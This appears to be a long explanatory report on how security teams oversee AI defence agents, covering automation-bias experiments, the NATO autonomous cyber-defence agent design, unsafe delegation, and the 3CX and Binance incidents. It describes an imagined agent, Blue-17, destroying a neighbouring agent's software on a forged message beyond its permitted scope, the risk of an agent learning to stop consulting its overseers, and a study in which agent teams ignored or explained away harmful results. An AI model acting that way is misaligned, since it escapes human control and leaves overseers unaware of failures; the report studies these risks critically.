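### Non-experts who could question a model

People may rely on a model differently when they can question it. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people without security expertise looked for phishing emails, and 24 people with a computer science background looked for attacks in network traffic records. Each person judged some examples alone and some in conversation with a language model.

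| Task | Measure | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Attacks caught | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing | Alarms that were right | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Network attacks | Attacks caught | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Network attacks | Alarms that were right | 100% | 73% | 78% |

People and the model together caught more network attacks than either did alone. Only one participant in that task asked just for a classification. Most of the others asked the model to analyse the data or look for anomalies, which gave them new information to judge. In Bono's trial, by contrast, participants received a finished verdict and could not question it.

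The results are encouraging, but each person judged only two network records alone and then two with the model, so practice may explain part of the gain. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also long out of date.

Across both tasks, people corrected a mistake after good advice 28 times, kept a wrong answer despite good advice 14 times, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 8 times. The last of these, over-reliance, was the least common, but it had few chances to occur because the models were seldom wrong. In the network task, about 6 of the 48 responses were wrong, and participants gave up a right answer 5 times.

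In the phishing task, people were also more likely to follow the model when it sounded definite. An agent that writes "this is not phishing" may therefore sway an analyst more than one that writes "I found no signs of phishing", even if both have the same evidence.

### Does experience protect analysts?

Experienced people also follow wrong advice, though less often than novices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

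People sometimes defer less to software than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second opinion after either an AI system or another person. The odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. But overall accuracy was lower with the AI, at 81% compared with 85%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

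### Judging before seeing the verdict

One remedy is for analysts to record their own verdict before they see the agent's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people who assessed the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the system's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

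Most of that advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43% then gave the right answer, compared with 34% of those who saw the assessment at the start, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that the software should keep the analyst's first verdict and send any disagreement with the agent to a second analyst, rather than let the first analyst change the answer.

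Judging before seeing the AI's assessment also has a drawback when the assessment is right. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of people who saw its assessment before judging got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed cases with an assistant built on GPT-4. They scored 85% on average when they consulted it first and 82% when they wrote their own answers first, which was not a significant difference. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not test whether either order protects doctors against bad advice. The assistant received the doctor's answer along with the case, and its supposedly independent analysis seemed to lean towards that answer. An agent should therefore finish its own investigation before it receives the analyst's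 verdict.

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports earlier research in which asking people why a suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which such steps may have made automation bias worse. Having analysts judge an alert before they see the agent's verdict also takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save, so it makes most sense for a sample of alerts and for decisions that are hard to reverse.

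An easier change is to put the evidence above the agent's summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people product reviews and AI summaries in different orders. Whichever came first anchored participants' opinions, and a summary that came second did not override that first impression. Participants also often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so analysts may not be able to say reliably whether an agent sways them.

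### Hiding the verdict

Singh and colleagues, who studied the chatbot queries at eSentire, recommended showing evidence without a "malicious" or "benign" label. Experiments on this idea have had mixed results. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that gave evidence for and against each option but recommended none. Decisions did not improve significantly, and participants made limited use of the evidence. The study also describes an earlier experiment in which a similar approach did improve decisions without taking longer.

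How an agent supports its verdict may affect an analyst's judgement more than whether the analyst sees the verdict. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read a model's reasoning or its one-sided explanation accepted more of its answers, including wrong ones. The answers people accepted were least often wrong when they saw arguments both for and against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Sources thus helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which they could not do just by becoming more or less suspicious of every answer. This supports linking an agent's claims to log entries, although neither study involved security analysts.

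A SOC could also hide the verdict on only some of the alerts the agent cleared. In the example of 1,000 emails, reviewing a random tenth of the cleared ones would take about three and a half hours and catch about two attacks. It would also help the SOC estimate how many attacks the agent misses. The SOC should mix the sampled emails with those the agent called malicious, because a separate pile labelled "cleared" would reveal the verdict.

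### Planting test cases

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This is a particular problem when analysts review cleared alerts, because nearly all of them are harmless. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planting extra targets can help. In one experiment, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and only 10% of the real displays contained either. Adding test displays with planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 69% to 74%.

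Detection of the letter that appeared in most of the tests rose from 71% to 79%. Detection of the other letter rose from 67% to 70%, an increase that could be due to chance. If the same applies in a SOC, planting tunnel alerts would help analysts notice tunnels but might not help them notice stolen passwords, so the planted alerts would need to cover the kinds of attack that matter most.

Airports already run similar tests, which many countries require. Screening software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some of these pictures look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. A SOC would have the same problem if analysts could recognise a planted alert by an odd computer name or a missing log. The SOC would also have to reveal each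 test straight after the analyst's decision, before anyone isolated a computer because of it.

A test for over-reliance needs to pair the planted attack with a false "benign" verdict from the agent, as in Bono's trial. Gan and Gan suggest testing the same people with and without the automated checker, on new cases with known answers. If people do worse with the checker than their own ability and its accuracy would predict, they may be deferring to it. These tests need many cases. With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, which is larger than the gap between Bono's two groups. Most SOCs would have to combine results from several analysts or many months.

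Testing analysts without the agent can also show whether they are losing the ability to judge for themselves. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The clinics could see this drop only in procedures performed without AI. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop.

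## How can people direct a defender that acts faster than they can follow?

The analyst's approval to isolate FIN-07 took three minutes, which is quick for a person but slow for software. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) studied a simple game in which a defender chooses, 40 times in a row, which part of a network to protect. People took six to eight minutes on average, while automated defenders took less than a tenth of a second. Nobody can approve each step of a defence at that speed, so people have to give directions before an attack and check the results afterwards.

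Losing contact with an agent also prevents people from directing it. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes agents that run on the device they defend, such as a drone or a self-driving car. These devices rarely have a security specialist on board, and sophisticated malware may block or fake their messages to a monitoring centre as one of its first steps.

### The NATO architecture

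Kott also worked on a design for such an agent in a NATO research group that began in 2016. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) assumes that malware is already on board a military vehicle, vessel or drone that often loses communications because of jamming or radio silence.

The agent has five main functions. It watches the system for signs of trouble, plans and selects a response, carries it out, learns from the result, and consults other agents or a command node when it can. While it acts, it monitors separately whether each action ran and what the action changed, so it need not assume that an action that ran also contained the threat.

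The architecture requires that a human controller be able to observe, direct and change the agent's actions. On request, the agent must report data that helps the controller judge whether it is still trustworthy. It must also follow rules of engagement, and it may delete or quarantine software only on its own computer. But Kott and colleagues concede that remote control is often impossible, so the agent must be able to work without it.

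They give an example of how the agent consults its command node:

1. The agent finds a program that behaves suspiciously and asks whether to delete it.
2. If an authenticated answer arrives, the agent checks whether it can carry out the order. It replies "will do" or explains why it cannot.
3. The agent acts, then reports success or explains the failure.
4. If no answer arrives, the agent decides for itself.

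The last step lets the agent decide for itself if no one answers, whereas under the approval form for FIN-07, no answer meant no isolation. An attacker who can cut the connection could exploit either rule, stopping the defence under the form's rule or removing human supervision of the agent under the last step's.

### Twenty-eight seconds without an answer

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) shows how this might work in an imagined incident, which the NATO report reprints. In the incident, an agent called Blue-17 defends a device against malware called Red-35. The times are only illustrative.

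| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Red-35 gets onto the device unnoticed |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks its command node for instructions |
| 3 | With no answer, Blue-17 asks two neighbouring agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting |
| 12 | Blue-17 diverts Red-35 into a honeypot, a decoy system where it can watch the malware |
| 23 | A reply arrives in Blue-23's name, but its digital signature is invalid |
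| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 replaces Blue-23 with a copy of itself |

The command node has under three seconds to answer before Blue-17 turns to its neighbours, and under twelve before it acts. A person could barely read the question in that time. Asking is useful only if software at the command node can answer, which in practice means somebody has already decided what it should say.

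Blue-17's first action suits the evidence. It is unsure about Red-35, so it chooses a honeypot, which preserves the malware for study and is fairly easy to reverse.

The attack on Blue-23 is harder to justify. An invalid signature is a good reason to reject a message, but somebody could have forged the message without compromising Blue-23. An attacker who knew about this behaviour might send forged replies to make the agents destroy one another. Blue-17 also acts on another device, although the architecture limits destructive actions to the agent's own computer. It would be safer to ignore Blue-23's messages until the command node confirms that Blue-23 is compromised.

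In the NATO report's version, Kott and colleagues warn against Blue-17 learning that asking the command node is generally fruitless. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could easily draw that conclusion, because an unanswered question takes time and brings no reward. The duty to ask should therefore be a rule that training cannot change.

### Instructions before the attack

Kott argues that people should not take control of the agent in the middle of a fight, and compares doing so to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road. The passenger is out of practice and probably less alert than the car. People are at an even greater disadvantage in cyber-defence, where events are shorter and involve much more information.

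This is an argument by analogy, without measurements. It is convincing for decisions that take seconds, but less so for the tunnel on FIN-07, which stayed open long enough for the analyst to phone the contractor. Kott also wants a clear protocol for passing responsibility between the agent and a remote centre, which would let people take over when an incident slows down.

Before deployment, people can set the agent's goals, choose the examples it learns from and test its behaviour. Later they can change its goals and constraints while it keeps running. Suppose that ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment, starts on FIN-07 at two in the morning. The existing instruction not to isolate a payroll computer without approval would let the encryption continue until somebody woke up. An instruction for fast action could be:

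- **Goals:** keep the payroll files readable and the employees' bank details inside the company.
- **Priority:** protect the bank details first, even if the payroll is late.
- **Forbidden:** deleting files, or changing anything on the payroll server.
- **If nobody answers within 20 seconds:** isolate FIN-07 and keep asking.

The last line should depend on the cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake. If the action would stop the attack, and a person would eventually give the right answer, acting without one is cheaper on average when:

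probability of attack > cost of a wrong action ÷ (cost of a wrong action + damage while waiting)

In an invented example, waiting during an attack would allow $20,000 of damage, and isolating FIN-07 needlessly would cost $1,000. The agent should then isolate FIN-07 if the probability of an attack is above 4.8%. Replacing wrongly deleted files would cost $50,000, so the agent should delete files only if that probability is above 71%. The agent can therefore act on weaker evidence when its action costs less to reverse.

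People give reinforcement-learning defenders their priorities as numbers. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained defenders in CybORG, a simulated factory network. On each turn, the defender loses 0.1 points for every ordinary computer and 1 point for every server that the attacker fully controls. It also loses 1 point whenever it restores a machine, and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the server that runs the factory.

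These numbers have consequences that the person who set them may not intend. Restoring an ordinary computer carries the same penalty as leaving it in the attacker's hands for ten turns. With fewer than ten turns left, the defender would score higher by leaving it alone, provided the attacker could not use it to spread or cause other damage.

A penalty also cannot forbid an action, because the defender will accept the penalty to avoid a larger loss. To forbid an action, people have to remove it from the defender's options. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that learns from past records which response steps can sensibly follow one another, then restricts the defender to those steps. However, a new kind of attack might require a step that the records do not support.

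### The account afterwards

After an attack, people need to know what the agent did. Kott recommends that it explain its actions, how it reached its decisions and what information it used. De Lucia and colleagues propose that the agent store compressed records while it is cut off and upload them once the connection improves. It would show people only the few alerts that matter to their mission. This saves time but could hide a mistake, so the full record should remain available.

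For the ransomware on FIN-07, the first message could be short:

> At 02:14:07, a program began encrypting payroll files. At 02:14:27, nobody had answered, so the agent isolated FIN-07. Thirty-one files are encrypted. The payroll server has not been checked. Choosing "release" will reconnect FIN-07.

The "release" option ends the isolation but doesn't undo all of its effects. If the payroll misses Friday's deadline, employees will be paid late even if the computer is then reconnected. Whoever writes the instructions should consider how long each action can last before its effects become permanent.

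Supervisors should also be careful about changing instructions after one bad result. In the game that Aref and colleagues studied, people protected the same part of the network again after 27–36% of successes but only 8–13% of failures. If they had chosen at random, they would have repeated their choice about 17% of the time. Switching after a failure can be sensible, but a good instruction will sometimes fail by chance, so supervisors should look at several incidents before replacing it.

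### The 2022 Cyber Coalition experiment

Researchers tested a prototype agent with human teams at NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia. Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, gave the agent to three of six teams at random. Argonne National Laboratory, which developed the prototype, says each team had to run the computers and power grid of an imaginary military base while attacking the other teams. None of the teams knew the networks beforehand. The agent collected data, mapped the links between attacks, traffic and targets, and advised its team on what to do next.

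The researchers measured total system uptime and asked the teams for their own reports. All six teams kept their power grids online, so that outcome could not show whether the agent helped. In their summary, the researchers claim no advantage for the teams that had it. They report that the test revealed ways to improve the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators.

Six teams were too few for a firm conclusion, whatever the result. Even if the three teams with the agent had taken the top three places, luck alone would produce that outcome 1 time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three teams from six. The teams were also attacking one another, so each team's uptime depended partly on its opponents' skill. Because the agent advised people who were present, the experiment provides little evidence about how to direct an agent that has to act alone.

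### People and a model in the same game

*Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) describes the Interactive Defense Game, built on CybORG, in which people and software defend the same simulated network. The screen lists each machine with its latest activity and how far the attacker has compromised it. The player selects a machine and chooses whether to monitor it, analyse it, remove malicious software or restore it from a backup. After clicking "Next", the player sees how many points have been lost to the attack.

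Each of 120 people played seven rounds of 25 steps against one of two automated attackers. Beeline goes straight for its target, while Meander tries to gain control of every machine. The researchers also ran a cognitive model, a program that imitates how people learn from experience. It stores past situations, actions and results, and chooses the action expected to work best based on these records. They ran 40 copies of the model for 2,000 rounds under each set of conditions.

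People and the model both did worse against Beeline than against Meander, but improved more against it. People learned more efficiently than the model. If a defender makes decisions much as people do, an operator may find it easier to predict and therefore to instruct. However, the researchers compared average performance and left predicting individual decisions for later work.

The people and the model also played separately, so neither had to explain anything to the other. The game waited for each player to click "Next", which removed the problem of speed.

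### Explaining what a defender has learned

A reinforcement-learning defender has a policy that determines its action in each situation. The policy is usually stored in a neural network whose numbers people cannot interpret directly. Foley and colleagues used three methods to make their defenders easier to understand.

The researchers first drew diagrams of the attackers' actions and their results. The diagrams showed that Meander explores the network widely in its first four steps, while Beeline follows a narrow path. From this, they derived a simple rule that identifies an attacker as Meander if it scans two different machines in those four steps.

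The defence was also divided between two specialists, each trained against one attacker, with a controller to choose between them. An operator who knows which specialist is active also knows which attacker it was trained against. The controller chooses only once, on the fourth step. If the attacker changed tactics later, an operator who noticed could have useful information for the defender.

The third method was to find out which inputs mattered, partly by removing some and measuring the effect on performance. The standard defender receives 52 yes-or-no inputs, four for each machine. Adding a 53rd, which indicated whether the defender's last action had succeeded, improved its best average score against Beeline from −13.5 to −12.2, where 0 is perfect. This shows that the input is useful overall, but not whether it determined a particular decision.

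These explanations helped the researchers design better defenders. They measured the defenders' scores, not whether operators made better decisions.

Other designs aim to show people when to be suspicious. The system in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* pairs a policy that concentrates on threats with a more cautious one, and shows a person how strongly the two disagree. A large disagreement could mark an action for review, but agreement is weaker evidence, because both policies might make the same mistake. A project described in SoS-VO's *Research Team Status* builds defenders from behaviour trees, which set out conditions and actions in a branching structure that people can read. The project also aims to measure confidence in the agent's actions while the agent runs.

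The game from Aref and colleagues is the closest test of whether such information helps people decide. They analysed the results of 80 online workers from software and IT services who had completed all 40 rounds. Half saw only the results of earlier rounds and the possible payoffs, and the other half also saw forecasts of the attacker's likely movements. The group with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data by value, compared with 85.3% for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

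The study could have missed a modest benefit. It was designed to detect only fairly large effects, and the attacker could compromise at most one of six parts per round, which kept all scores close together. Participants also chose which version to play, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who saw forecasts finished faster, either because the forecasts helped them focus or because they followed the numbers without thinking.

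The forecasts described the attacker rather than a defender's reasoning, and the participants chose every action themselves. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about explanations of an automated defender, and it does not indicate that such explanations would improve an operator's decisions.

### A language model as interpreter

A language model could translate between an operator and a fast defender without having to keep up with the attack. Before an attack, it might turn an instruction like "keep the payroll running" into goals and forbidden actions for the defender. Afterwards, it might summarize the defender's log for the operator.

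Some evidence suggests that AI can help with the planning. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compared an AI agent's plans for what to defend first and how to allocate resources with those of 17 expert teams in the same exercise. The study concludes that AI can greatly speed up these decisions, but that people still need to work with it in complex situations. Because the plans were meant for human leaders, the study didn't test whether AI can help people write instructions for an automated defender.

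A mistranslation could do more harm here than in an ordinary report, because the defender might act on it many times before anyone noticed. For example, "Keep the payroll running" could become a ban on isolating FIN-07 under any circumstances. The operator should therefore approve the exact rules the defender will receive, but only after seeing how it acts under them in a few simulated attacks, including one in which nobody answers its questions.

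## How does a wrong picture of the situation lead to unsafe delegation?

People decide how much authority to give an agent based on what they believe about the network and the agent. Delegation is unsafe when the agent has more authority than the person would grant if they knew the true state of the network, the agent or the evidence.

Whether delegation is unsafe does not depend on the outcome. A SOC manager who lets an agent isolate computers, knowing that one isolation in 20 will be a mistake, has accepted a known risk. A manager who wrongly believes the rate is one in 1,000, and would otherwise have insisted on approval, has delegated unsafely even if nothing goes wrong. Authority can also become unsafe after somebody grants it. If an intruder takes over an analyst's account, all of that account's permissions become too broad, even though nobody has changed them.

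### From a missing log to a released computer

Suppose the SOC isolates FIN-07 at 22:09 on Thursday, as in the earlier example, but an intruder has already reached the payroll server. The SIEM still receives no logs from that server.

| Time | What somebody writes or decides | What the next reader does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22:15 | Agent's report: "No connections from FIN-07 to the payroll server found" | The SIEM has no logs from the server, so the search could not have found any |
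| Thursday 22:40 | Analyst's handover note: "FIN-07 isolated, no sign of spread" | "No sign" refers to a single search |
| Friday 02:00 | Night shift's agent, summarising the note: "Incident contained" | Nobody has examined the server |
| Friday 07:30 | SOC manager lets the agent release isolated payroll computers without approval, so that the payroll goes out on time | |
| Friday 09:00 | Agent reconnects FIN-07, and the clerk sends the payroll | |

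Overnight, the intruder changed the employees' account numbers on the server, so the wages go to the intruder.

The first two messages are literally true, and the manager's decision would be reasonable if the third were also true. The information that would have changed the decision disappeared at 22:15, more than nine hours before the delegation. The new permission also covers every payroll computer and remains in force after the incident until somebody withdraws it.

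### Three findings from plants and cockpits

Researchers studied this kind of failure long before SOCs had agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Automation makes both jobs harder. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who seldom controls the process by hand will do it badly in an emergency. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Someone who takes over needs time to learn what the process has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.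 Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they rarely intervene.

When an agent closes the routine alerts in a SOC, analysts are left with the few it could not resolve, so they see less of the ordinary activity that teaches them what is normal. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and many SOCs are probably in that position now. One analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* feared that a SOC would eventually produce a generation that depends entirely on language models.

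In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with different amounts of help from an expert system. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide than people who had worked without it. Under full automation, people still noticed the basic facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

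An analyst who takes over FIN-07 after the agent has run 60 searches may likewise be able to list the alerts and say when FIN-07 was isolated, but not know why the agent stopped looking at the payroll server. The analyst would then have little basis for deciding whether to reconnect FIN-07 except the agent's conclusion.

The third problem is mode confusion, in which a person gives an instruction that suits one mode of a system while the system is in another. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, a descent about four times as fast. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods pointed out that newer cockpit systems could also change mode without a direct command from the pilot, so pilots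 could no longer keep track of the mode just by remembering their own commands.

Many security tools can run in a trial mode that records what they would have blocked without blocking it. An analyst who thinks the agent's isolation tool is live when it is in trial mode will leave an attack running. The opposite mistake is to think the agent can only advise when it has permission to act, and to answer "yes, isolate it" meaning only to comment on a draft. The mode can also change without a new command. Under an instruction such as "if nobody answers within 20 seconds, isolate FIN-07", the agent switches from asking to acting when the analyst does nothing.

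### Easy alerts as proof for hard ones

A good record is the most natural reason to give an agent more authority, but it mostly reflects how the agent handled common alerts. In a hypothetical example, an agent triages 1,000 alerts. It gets all 980 routine ones right and 12 of the 20 unusual ones, so its accuracy is 99.2%. The SOC then lets it close alerts on finance computers, where half the alerts are unusual. If the agent is as accurate as before on each kind of alert, its overall accuracy there will be 80%.

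Even if the agent had got all 20 unusual alerts right, its true error rate on such alerts could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The record may also be too favourable, because some mistakes take longer to come to light than others. If the agent isolates the wrong computer, the computer's owner phones within minutes, but if it closes an alert about a real attack, there may be no complaint for months, and until then the SOC will count the closure as a success. An agent's record on closing alerts is therefore the least reliable part of its record, unless somebody rechecks a sample.

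Delegation sometimes happens without anyone deciding on it. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a SOC manager predicted that people would get used to a language model working well, first in daily life and then at work, until "they skip the review, because it's easier". The analyst would still formally make every decision. A few other participants admitted that they already did not always check a model's output.

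### Why practitioners fear over-reliance more than hallucination

The manager was one of 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations whom the researchers interviewed between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees included analysts, engineers, managers, security chiefs and people who test defences by attacking them. The researchers asked each to rate five risks of language models: hallucination (invented or inaccurate output), bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews.

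Participants regarded hallucination as serious too, but ranked over-reliance higher, mainly because it can lead to missed attacks. An invented detail does little harm if an analyst catches it, but an analyst who accepts it may close an alert about a real attack. A majority therefore wanted models to err towards false alarms. However, the earlier test of hedging suggested that analysts may learn to ignore a model that does so constantly.

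Participants attributed over-reliance mostly to people and working conditions. Junior analysts trust suggestions more than senior analysts do. Time pressure and exhaustion tempt analysts to accept an answer, and a wrong explanation can be coherent enough to persuade them. Some participants also thought that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. One difficulty is that some believed only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought that models help junior staff the most.

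Many wanted to adopt the models anyway. They said that competitors were investing and that defenders had to keep up with attackers who use the same technology. Security chiefs added that nobody could handle the volume of alerts by hand. An analyst argued that acting late is sometimes riskier than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock a mistakenly locked account the next day. That argument is fair for easily reversed actions, but it does not apply to closing an alert, because closing one by mistake delays the response.

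Few participants had adopted the safeguards they discussed. Nearly all mentioned having a model look up relevant documents before it answers, as a way to reduce errors, but only one reported doing so. None had further trained a model on their own data, though many recommended it.

These are opinions, and the ranking covers only the five risks that the researchers chose. The participants volunteered for a study about language models and worked mainly in Western Europe. They may also have exaggerated how carefully they check output, in which case over-reliance is more common than it appears from the interviews.

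### How doubts and failures drop out of the record

A caveat reaches the person who needs it only if every summary along the way keeps it. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping the caveat, it will get through four of them only 41% of the time. Both software and people drop caveats. The university's analysts did so when they filed uncertain drafts as benign.

Repetition can then make the weakened finding look stronger. In the earlier FIN-07 example, a search that would have revealed half of such attacks found nothing, which lowered the chance of an attack from 10% to 5.3%. If a second agent repeats this result in a summary and a third repeats it in a briefing, a manager may mistake the three statements for three independent searches, which would lower the chance to 1.4%. The chance is still 5.3%, but only a reader who can trace all three statements to the same search will know this.

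Reports of completed actions cause a similar error. A monthly report might show that the agent completed 198 of 200 isolations, and a manager might take this as a reason to let it work without approval. But the figure measures how reliably the tool carries out commands, not whether the agent chose the right computers or whether any attacker was still active elsewhere.

### Several agents, and nobody warns the analyst

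Using several agents could make a lost warning more likely if each agent leaves the warning to the others. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of warning the analyst about the missing server logs. Three such agents, acting independently, would all stay silent only once in 1,000 cases. But if relying on the others lowered each agent's chance to 30%, the analyst would hear from at least one of them only 66% of the time, compared with 90% for a single agent.

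Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and there is now evidence of it in language-model agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model). One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the result showed which one the agents gave up.

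The teams caught fewer cases than the single agents. The difference was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. A SOC therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

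Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts to find what went wrong. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, so they discovered harmful results less often. When they discovered a problem, they were less likely to try to fix it, and more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points, which could be due to chance. This is a correlation, and the link was weaker in the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

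Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. In the sepsis task, these included having agents review each other's work, telling every programmer it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring programmers to report concerns to the project manager. A duty to report has little effect on agents that never run the test that would reveal a problem. A group chat helped some models.

The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, the two measures together raised the score by 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the document alone.

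For FIN-07, the equivalent would be to make one agent responsible for telling the analyst what nobody has checked. The study supports this only indirectly, because it used no security tasks, tested only Claude models, and measured whether agents fixed problems rather than whether they warned a person. The safety lead also had the power to make changes, so it is unclear whether responsibility alone would be enough. A SOC would still have good reason to try responsibility alone first, since giving an agent permission to change anything is itself a large delegation.

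### 3CX: correct alarms taken for false ones

People pass responsibility around in the same way, as happened at 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses. In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in 3CX's desktop application, and the company sent the application to customers as a normal update with a valid 3CX signature.

On 22 March, customers began reporting on 3CX's forum that a SentinelOne security product was flagging the application, and asked whether these were false alarms. A member of 3CX's support staff suggested that the product might be reacting to Electron, the common framework the application was built on, and said 3CX could not contact every antivirus maker about such events. On 29 March, another security company, CrowdStrike, announced that the application was being used in an attack. The next day, 3CX told its customers to uninstall it.

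The alarms were right, but they were easy to dismiss because security products sometimes flag legitimate software, and 3CX's signature made the file look legitimate. The signature proved only that 3CX had issued the file, and the attackers had changed the software before 3CX signed it.

The number of complaints also did little to show whether the alarm was false, because a faulty detection rule would raise the same alarm for every customer, just as a malicious update would. Evidence of what the application was doing, such as a changed file or a connection to an unfamiliar server, could have distinguished the two. SentinelOne's customers had the alarms and 3CX had the original code, so neither had everything needed to tell them apart. The customers asked 3CX, which referred them back to SentinelOne.

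An administrator who accepted the innocent explanation could tell the security product to ignore the application, letting it run without further checks. That is a form of delegation, and nobody who knew about the malicious code would have allowed it. A SOC agent that learned from those administrators' verdicts could have extended the exception to other computers.

It is not publicly known how many customers made such exceptions, or how many attacks a faster response would have prevented. A faster response may have helped, because the malicious code typically waited a week or more before contacting its server. The security company Mandiant later traced the break-in to a 3CX employee who had installed a trading program that attackers had also tampered with.

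### Binance: trusted tools in the wrong hands

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the sequence that the company published five days later:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a fake version of a common developer tool. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials.
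2. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a test assignment onto a work computer. It contained malware that the computer's security software missed.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and used the tool to compromise two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June.
4. That computer held a token, a digital credential that allowed its holder to start programs on Binance's systems. On 29 October the attackers used it to run a malicious script, and Binance's wallets sent them the money. The transfers that Binance lists took about four minutes.

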